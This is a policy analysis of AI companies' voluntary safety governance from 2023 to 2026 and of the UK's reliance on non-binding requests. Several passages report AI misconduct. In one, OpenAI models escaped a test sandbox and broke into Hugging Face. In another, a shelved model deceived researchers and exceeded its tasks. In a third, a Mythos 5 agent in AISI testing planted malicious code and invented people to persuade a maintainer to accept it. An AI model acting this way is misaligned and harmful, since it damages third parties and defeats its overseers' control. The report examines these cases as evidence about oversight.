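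The India test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the directors had little confidence in the information reaching them. They had not known in advance about the public launch of ChatGPT. The board reversed its decision when Microsoft worked to restore Altman and OpenAI's staff sided with him. The crisis coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares, which gave staff a financial reason to want the crisis to end quickly.

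DSIT's suggestion that boards sign off on scaling policies assumes that directors get accurate information and can enforce their decisions. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive and used it, but he was reinstated within a week. McCauley told the court that failures like this were a reason for stronger government regulation.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike's new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge. A source said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

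Leike had just resigned, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account and told Fortune that access worsened after the board crisis, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. Fortune (2024) reported later that month that OpenAI had disbanded the team after his resignation. Leike joined Anthropic. Campbell's team, which worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, also closed in 2024.

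The evidence that OpenAI underfunded the team is fairly strong, though most of it comes from unnamed insiders. Whether the company broke its promise is harder to settle, because the four-year period runs until mid-2027. OpenAI could argue that it still had time and could spend the computing power on similar research elsewhere. This argument is less convincing because OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use that computing power.

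The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI would have to give the team 20 over four years, an average of 5 a year. If the company used 500 units in 2026, the team's share that year would be 1%. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed for the real calculation, so only people inside the company could tell how far short it had fallen.

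### Who decides under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI was quicker to keep its promise of a policy on catastrophic risk. It published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

The framework created a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of sending this group regular reports, running safety drills and helping to arrange third-party audits. Under the plan, the advisory group sends its own reports to both executives and the board. Executives make the decisions and the board can reverse them, according to Tong in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*.

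This division of powers allows quick decisions, but it leaves them to the people under the most pressure to release a model. The board's power to reverse a decision is useful only if the directors hear about it in time, and the previous directors had complained a month earlier that they did not. Sending the board the reports was a sensible response to that problem.

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee within its board. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, kept the same basic arrangement, in which an advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board committee "provides oversight". The advisory group now reviews one report on what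 a model can do and another on its safeguards before it recommends whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

The committee has used its power to delay OpenAI's models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk case that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He also reported no resistance from the company. His testimony appears in a review of OpenAI by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the company's later restructuring. Kolter did not say publicly which models the committee had delayed or what it had found. The companies' 2023 responses had contained no examples of such delays.

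In October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that made its business a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing it. Under these agreements, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can stop a model's release, and directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety. The attorneys general gave the committee's authority some outside backing, which the Preparedness Framework alone could not provide.

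Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can use this authority well. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the business. The nonprofit and the corporation also have almost the same directors. Kolter was the only person who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second such director within a year, but had not done so ten months after the restructuring.

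In May 2026 OpenAI published a further policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It is meant as a legal minimum, and the Preparedness Framework still covers cases where the company goes further. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. For instance, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on tests, but under the new one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input".

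Under this arrangement, OpenAI risks a legal penalty for breaking the weaker promises but mainly criticism for breaking the stronger ones, though a company can reasonably keep its legal duties separate from its ambitions. OpenAI listed METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies and two general standards for managing AI risk among the influences on the newer policy, but not the UK catalogue.

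### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident tested how OpenAI's staff passed a warning to their superiors.

OpenAI had several warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

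The group concluded that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Some of this is hindsight, since engineers often see odd behaviour that turns out to be harmless. But restarting the tests after a crash was a safety decision, and it is unclear who made it or whether the board's committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for training runs on its most capable models, which requires about 20% more computing. It also paused some training for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold and announced that it would rewrite the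 Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI was already late with the rewrite. The April 2025 version of its framework left safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, the highest, to a later update, which OpenAI planned to make before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cyber security. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the framework still set no safeguards for such a model, so OpenAI was improvising them. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra when the model approached the threshold, as a scaling policy is meant to ensure. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

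Accounts also differ on who is responsible for the framework inside OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Madry, the team's first leader, moved to other work in 2024, and OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026.

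In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers, including OpenAI itself, should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. This would bring review to a much earlier stage, since the Deployment Safety Board had considered only releases. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this requirement and described full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

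### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic strengthened its internal governance in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. The first version had made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for compliance. Under the second, the officer also approved decisions to train or release a model, based on its test results and safeguards. Anthropic said that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, held the post. Kaplan had real influence in the company, but he also helped to lead the research he was supposed to check.

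The second version also included the anonymous reporting channel for staff that Anthropic had promised by level 3. Reports went to the officer, or to a board member if they concerned the officer's conduct, and Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation. Under the policy, an employee who thought managers were placing a model at too low a level could now safely say so. The channel came several months before the deadline, since Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.

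Anthropic also promised to have an outside party review, about once a year, whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. In the same announcement it admitted some lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late. The delay was trivial, but admitting such lapses makes the company more believable if it reports no serious ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dropped its promise to stop training whenever the required safeguards were not ready. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME magazine that nobody would benefit if the company stopped while its competitors carried on.

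This argument has some merit, since a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it allowed an exception only for extreme emergencies. The rule that its board must approve changes could not stop the company from openly abandoning the promise, which supports Paul Christiano's preference for independent oversight.

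Anthropic dropped the clearest rule outsiders had for judging its decisions. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases, so outsiders gained more information about those decisions.

### The other five companies

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In 2023 its Responsibility and Safety Council had only made recommendations. Under the February 2025 version, governance bodies would approve the company's plan for dealing with a model that reached a warning threshold. The framework named this council as one of the possible bodies, alongside an AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. This gave the council a stronger role on paper, but the wording allowed any of the three to give approval and did not specify which had the final say. The AGI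 Safety Council may have developed from the expert committee that Google DeepMind was considering in 2023.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published safety frameworks in February 2025, as they had agreed to do at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Meta's was the biggest change, because its 2023 response had not covered when it would hold back a model. The new framework set out levels of risk at which Meta would not release a model or would stop developing it. Amazon similarly committed not to release a model above its thresholds without suitable safeguards. Microsoft also published the first of its promised annual governance reports in May 2024.

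Inflection's promise that its safety team could delay launches became largely irrelevant when the company stopped building frontier models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses.

### Two scoring studies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how well companies had kept those commitments. They covered the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, including all seven that answered the UK. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its public documents showed it had met. They used only evidence available by 31 December 2024.

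The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft each scored at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta and Inflection, scored zero on this measure. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had published nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret.

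None of the study's indicators covers boards, responsible officers or internal audits. The closest is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

OpenAI's first place also shows a limit of the method. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks because they considered it fairer to judge companies by what they choose to disclose, so the reports about computing power and the accounts of the India test could not lower OpenAI's score. Their main recommendation, which addresses this problem, is that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them. They suggest that companies report publicly on each commitment after, for example, six months.

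In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored what 12 companies had promised in their frontier safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest total score (34%) and Cohere, a Canadian company, the lowest (8%). The table gives the median score in each area and the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

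| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the typical company and the best available practice is by far the largest in risk governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because governance can borrow from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. If so, companies could improve governance faster than any other part of their frameworks, since at least one competitor has already written down most of what they need.

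The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati company, scored 25% each and the rest scored zero. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

Like the 2023 scores, these scores measure documents rather than conduct. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear explanation. They made their assessment before Anthropic decided to drop its commitment to pause, so Anthropic's 34% score applies to an earlier policy.

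### The evidence from late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company holding back a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned an October launch and expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

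Gomez and colleagues told auditors to look for decisions like this one, in which OpenAI gave up an upgrade only weeks after the previous model's launch. The public accounts do not establish whether the Safety Advisory Group, the executives or the board committee made the decision, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's caution that month than of how well its framework works. After the Hugging Face incident, the company also had an unusually strong reason to avoid another failure. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

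Within about a week of the cancellation, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, an October 2026 article by Digital Market Reports. Both could be right, because a company can stop one dangerous model and still make it difficult for staff to raise concerns about the next. Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI reached its safety judgements, but he was one employee, and the company has not published a regular staff survey that might show how many colleagues agreed with him.

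Outside checks also became more thorough that autumn. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

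This is more than any company had offered in October 2023. An outsider saw internal evidence, disagreed with the company's published account and was able to say so. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it was relying on what it expected from future models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers to speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

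OpenAI began a similar experiment on 16 November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, a procedure for settling disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. Talking to employees could be especially useful, since they may know about bypassed reviews or ignored warnings that never reached a written report. But this is a pilot, and OpenAI can decide whether to continue it.

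## What non-binding status meant for the UK government, 2023 to 2026

Companies could decide which outside checks to accept, because no UK law required any. DSIT's catalogue created no duties or deadlines, appointed no regulator and provided no form for the reports it recommended. When a company ignored a governance practice, ministers could criticise it in public, revise the text or propose a law, but over the next three years they mostly repeated the request.

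### The promised revision

DSIT wrote that the catalogue "will need updating regularly". In February 2024, the government promised an update by the end of that year in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its reply to the White Paper consultation. Ministers also planned to encourage AI companies to develop their scaling policies during 2024.

No updated edition seems to have appeared. This may be because a general election in July 2024 replaced the ministers who had promised one, and because companies were publishing new policies so quickly that any revision would soon have been out of date. A lack of staff is a less likely reason, since the number of government staff working on AI grew from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at AISI.

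A second edition could have corrected known faults, such as the confusion between capability and risk thresholds, and replaced some of the vaguest governance wording with examples from company policies.

Officials do not seem to have published an assessment of the seven company responses. In February 2024 the government treated the publication of the responses as the achievement, on the grounds that it increased transparency and encouraged safe practice. Officials may have assessed the responses privately, but private advice puts less pressure on a company than a published comparison, which outside researchers had to produce.

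DSIT had also suggested that companies update the authorities every 12 months on how they govern themselves. There is no public sign that any authority received one of these updates. AISI was the obvious recipient, but the government described it as "not a regulator" and expected it to exchange information with companies voluntarily. Microsoft publishes an annual governance report that officials can read, but the company decides what goes into it.

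### The plan for binding duties

In their February 2024 response, ministers acknowledged the limits of voluntary measures. They expected every country to eventually want mandatory rules for developers of the most powerful models. Companies were competing intensely to release better models, and their commercial incentives might not match the public good. Voluntary governance would become much harder if many more companies began to build such models.

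The government listed risk management, accountability and corporate governance among the possible legal duties. These would apply only to a few developers, which officials might identify by the computing power used to train a model and by tests of what it could do. Such duties could have made Practice 7, on internal accountability and outside verification, law. But ministers had not decided whether developers should face specific governance requirements, and listed that as a question to discuss with experts.

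They also set conditions for legislating. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and ministers would need to have found targeted measures that worked better. Ministers would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and conclude that existing legal powers could not address the risk. They would need to be confident that a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

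The condition about companies' behaviour was hard to apply because the voluntary arrangement gave ministers little evidence of whether companies were keeping their promises. The government could easily mistake a lack of reported breaches for compliance. For example, Microsoft had bypassed the Deployment Safety Board in India before the catalogue came out, and the public learned of it much later.

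In the same document, ministers admitted that another voluntary effort had failed. The Intellectual Property Office had brought AI developers and copyright holders together to write a code of practice, but it had become clear that they would not agree on an effective one. The two sides had opposing commercial interests, and a company is also least likely to follow a safety practice voluntarily when it conflicts with the company's commercial interests.

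Business groups welcomed the decision to wait. Computer Weekly quoted Benjamin Reid of the Confederation of British Industry, who praised the government for avoiding "the temptation to rush to legislate". Ministers were due to report again on the possible new duties by the end of 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, but they lost office before then.

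### The bill that did not arrive

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's legislative plans, mentioned such requirements but did not include an AI bill. In December 2024 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, published a paper about the "Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill", so at least some specialists still expected one.

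Nearly two years later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Their report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Eight of them concern matters covered by DSIT's voluntary requests in 2023.

| Gap in November 2026 | DSIT's related request to companies in October 2023 |
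|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Set your own risk thresholds |
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Give external evaluators enough time and access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Let outsiders verify that you follow your scaling policy |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | Assess risks before training and be ready to halt it |
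| No required safety evidence before release | Assess risks and inform the authorities before release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Report incidents and near-misses to the authorities |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | Restrict a model if its safeguards are not ready |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Try small or reversible releases first |

The other two gaps are liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

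By 2026, several companies had published risk thresholds and some had accepted outside evaluators, so the overlap does not mean that companies ignored all these requests. But the committee was concerned that the government could not require companies to meet any of them. It wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. It recommended a combination of measures, including a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

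### AISI's access to models

Access to unreleased models is a good test of the voluntary approach because only the companies could grant it and refusals sometimes became public. At the Bletchley summit, governments and companies agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. Leading companies also pledged to give AISI priority access, but the pledge did not oblige any of them to provide a particular model by a particular date.

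Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had yet to let AISI test their models before release. By the end of that year, AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they came out.

The government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends, covers evaluations since November 2023. These involved more than 30 models, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. That is a lot of testing for a body with no power to demand anything, but the total includes some open-source models, which AISI could presumably have downloaded without anyone's cooperation.

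Some of the access was extensive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, versions not available to the public, and internal security information. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the researchers looked for ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and the company changed its defences in response. This is close to the external evaluation DSIT recommended in 2023.

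In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times first reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, who said the decision had caused concern in government. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that it was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

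Mythos 5.1 was an especially important model to test. It shares an underlying model with the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but lets vetted researchers do sensitive cyber security and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. AISI could test Fable 5.1 after its release, but those blocks would limit what it could learn about the underlying model's capabilities, and its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

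Anthropic's reason is unclear. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but Ticong points out that AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, under a similar restriction. In those tests, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, which may have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1, but neither side has confirmed this.

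The US government may also have been involved. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A US official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The policy might also explain Mythos 5.1, though it does not fit easily with AISI's earlier access to Mythos 5. The White House wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

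The White House soon dropped the request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that US developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

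AISI's experience partly supports both sides of the argument about legislation. Companies gave it valuable access for about two years without a law requiring it. But it lost some of that access within weeks, and ministers had to win it back by persuasion. A UK law could have given AISI a claim against Anthropic, though probably not a very useful one if the White House was telling the company to do the opposite.

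### The government's position in late 2026

On 12 October, the day the government confirmed AISI's access, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. The published speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), compares the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833. Narayan concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also suggests that such institutions need laws, since the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and AISI does not.

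Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers were still divided over how far any rules should go and which risks they should cover. Later that month, Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the government had added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause becomes law and works as Smith describes, it could fill part of the gap in AISI's powers, although it would not require a board to approve anything.

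On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted international agreement on four "guardrails": people could step in when AI goes wrong, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage those risks, and AI would serve the public good. He hoped to secure a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI would publish proposed international standards. Burnham also asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations.

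Two of these guardrails, incident reporting and independent checks, closely match requests that DSIT made in 2023. Burnham did not announce a frontier AI bill. His office's summary of the cyber security bill mentions a duty to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, but no power to inspect AI developers. He did put another £500 million into the government's side of the arrangement, for work that included testing frontier AI and improving cyber defences.

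The government wanted international agreement before any dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC this was because a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models and one country could not pass effective rules alone, according to Constantin's *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026).

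### Where similar requests gained more force

Governance requests like those in the catalogue became firmer elsewhere. The first case was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK arranged with South Korea for the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including all seven that had answered Donelan's letter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025, and California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, two months later.

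| Document | Legal force | Responsibility for risk | Culture and staff concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK catalogue, 2023 | None | Board sign-off and named individuals, as options | Security culture; no protected channel for safety concerns |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None, but companies signed in public | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Not covered |
| EU code, 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Define who oversees, owns, monitors and checks risk | Healthy risk culture; no retaliation against staff |
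| California SB 53, in force 2026 | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance | Anonymous reporting channel; legal protection for some staff |

Like the catalogue, the Seoul commitments were not legally binding, but each company that signed them promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies signed after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to 20, but only twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. The public could still see which signatories had missed the deadline, which was impossible with the catalogue because it had no signatories or deadline.

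The EU code covers much of what DSIT left out. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make someone responsible for risk at each level of the company, and the code suggests doing this through a board committee, a chief risk officer and internal audit. The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. As signs of a healthy risk culture, the code lists staff being able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but the AI Act still applies to them.

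SB 53 is less detailed on governance but has more direct legal force. A large developer must publish its own framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must report serious safety incidents to the state. It must also give staff who assess or manage severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates on its response to the person who made the report, and brief its directors every quarter. The junior tester at the invented company Calder would probably be covered, but a contractor or a colleague in sales probably would not.

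The law would do less about Calder's policy. In the minimal version of the example, the company's only safeguard against hacking was a ban in its terms of use. Under SB 53, Calder would have to publish that policy and could be fined for breaking it, but a weak policy is easy to follow. The law also requires companies to explain how they assess whether their safeguards are adequate, so critics would have more information for judging them.

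In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written for California and the EU, OpenAI responded to the prospect of legal enforcement by promising less than it does in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, as a company's lawyers would probably advise. A legislature that turns voluntary promises into duties therefore needs to set some of the content itself, or companies may promise less.

There is little evidence that the catalogue led to these later rules. Its strongest link is to the Seoul commitments. In February 2024 the government announced that it would encourage companies to develop scaling policies, and three months later it helped arrange a public promise to do so. The commitments also define frontier AI in almost the same words that the UK used for the Bletchley summit. But this evidence suggests the influence of the UK government's wider campaign more than that of any one document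 in it.

The EU code and SB 53 resemble the UK document, but the evidence does not show that either drew on it. All three call for thresholds, safeguards matched to them and some form of accountability. The EU and California's legislators could have taken these ideas, as DSIT had, from the company policies that METR and Anthropic pioneered in 2023. The legislators also had their own expert report to draw on.

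### Was a voluntary approach justified?

The case for voluntary measures was strongest in the autumn of 2023, when speed mattered most. Donelan received the companies' policies within two months of asking for them, and Parliament could not have passed a careful law in that time. A voluntary measure can also give a government time to prepare a law, but the UK had still not introduced its law three years later. California had SB 53 in force about 15 months after its governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill.

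Defenders also say the science was too immature for fixed rules. In February 2024 ministers warned that premature rules could miss the real risks and quickly go out of date. This was a good reason not to write a particular test score into law, and it still partly holds because evaluators continue to disagree about what test results mean. But it is a weak argument against requiring named officers, staff protection and incident reports, since the EU and California set rules on these subjects without first settling how to measure dangerous capabilities.

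A voluntary document is also easier to revise than a statute, but the government seems not to have revised "Emerging processes", even after promising an update. Companies revised their own policies freely, and no UK authority had any say when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

The defenders' best argument after 2023 is that companies cooperated. AISI's researchers saw unreleased systems and persuaded a company to improve its safeguards, and a more hostile relationship might have ended that. Reynolds's warning about losing access is also plausible, since Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But the UK lost early access to several models in September 2026 because of a decision in Washington, even though it had not passed any law.

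Critics of the voluntary approach predicted that companies would adopt the easy practices and neglect the rest. The evidence on governance mostly supports this prediction. Board approval of scaling policies was rare in 2023, and executive risk officers were still rare in 2025. Some practices did not suit every company, so selective adoption is not always a fault. But a company has less excuse for lacking an officer accountable for risk than for omitting a technical measure that does not fit its models.

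The critics have a stronger case when they say that the UK had no remedy. When a company bypassed a review, weakened a promise or withheld a model from AISI, ministers could only complain or negotiate. A remedy would matter less if rivals and the press could punish companies for broken promises, but they often found out late, as with the bypassed review in India.

Competitive pressure also weakened voluntary promises, as ministers had expected, and Anthropic cited it when abandoning the pause. A law that binds every competitor would remove that excuse, but the committee of MPs acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. This supports the government's wish for an international agreement. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies that operate in Britain to report incidents or protect whistleblowers, which would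 cost them little and would not slow their models down.

By late 2026, several of the government's conditions for legislating looked close to being met. Not all companies had carried out voluntary measures effectively, and MPs had found existing powers inadequate. The remaining dispute was over the last condition, that a law should reduce risk without unduly harming innovation and competition. Reynolds feared that the UK would lose access to the best models if it legislated. California's SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, so it was too early to tell from the state's experience whether he was right.
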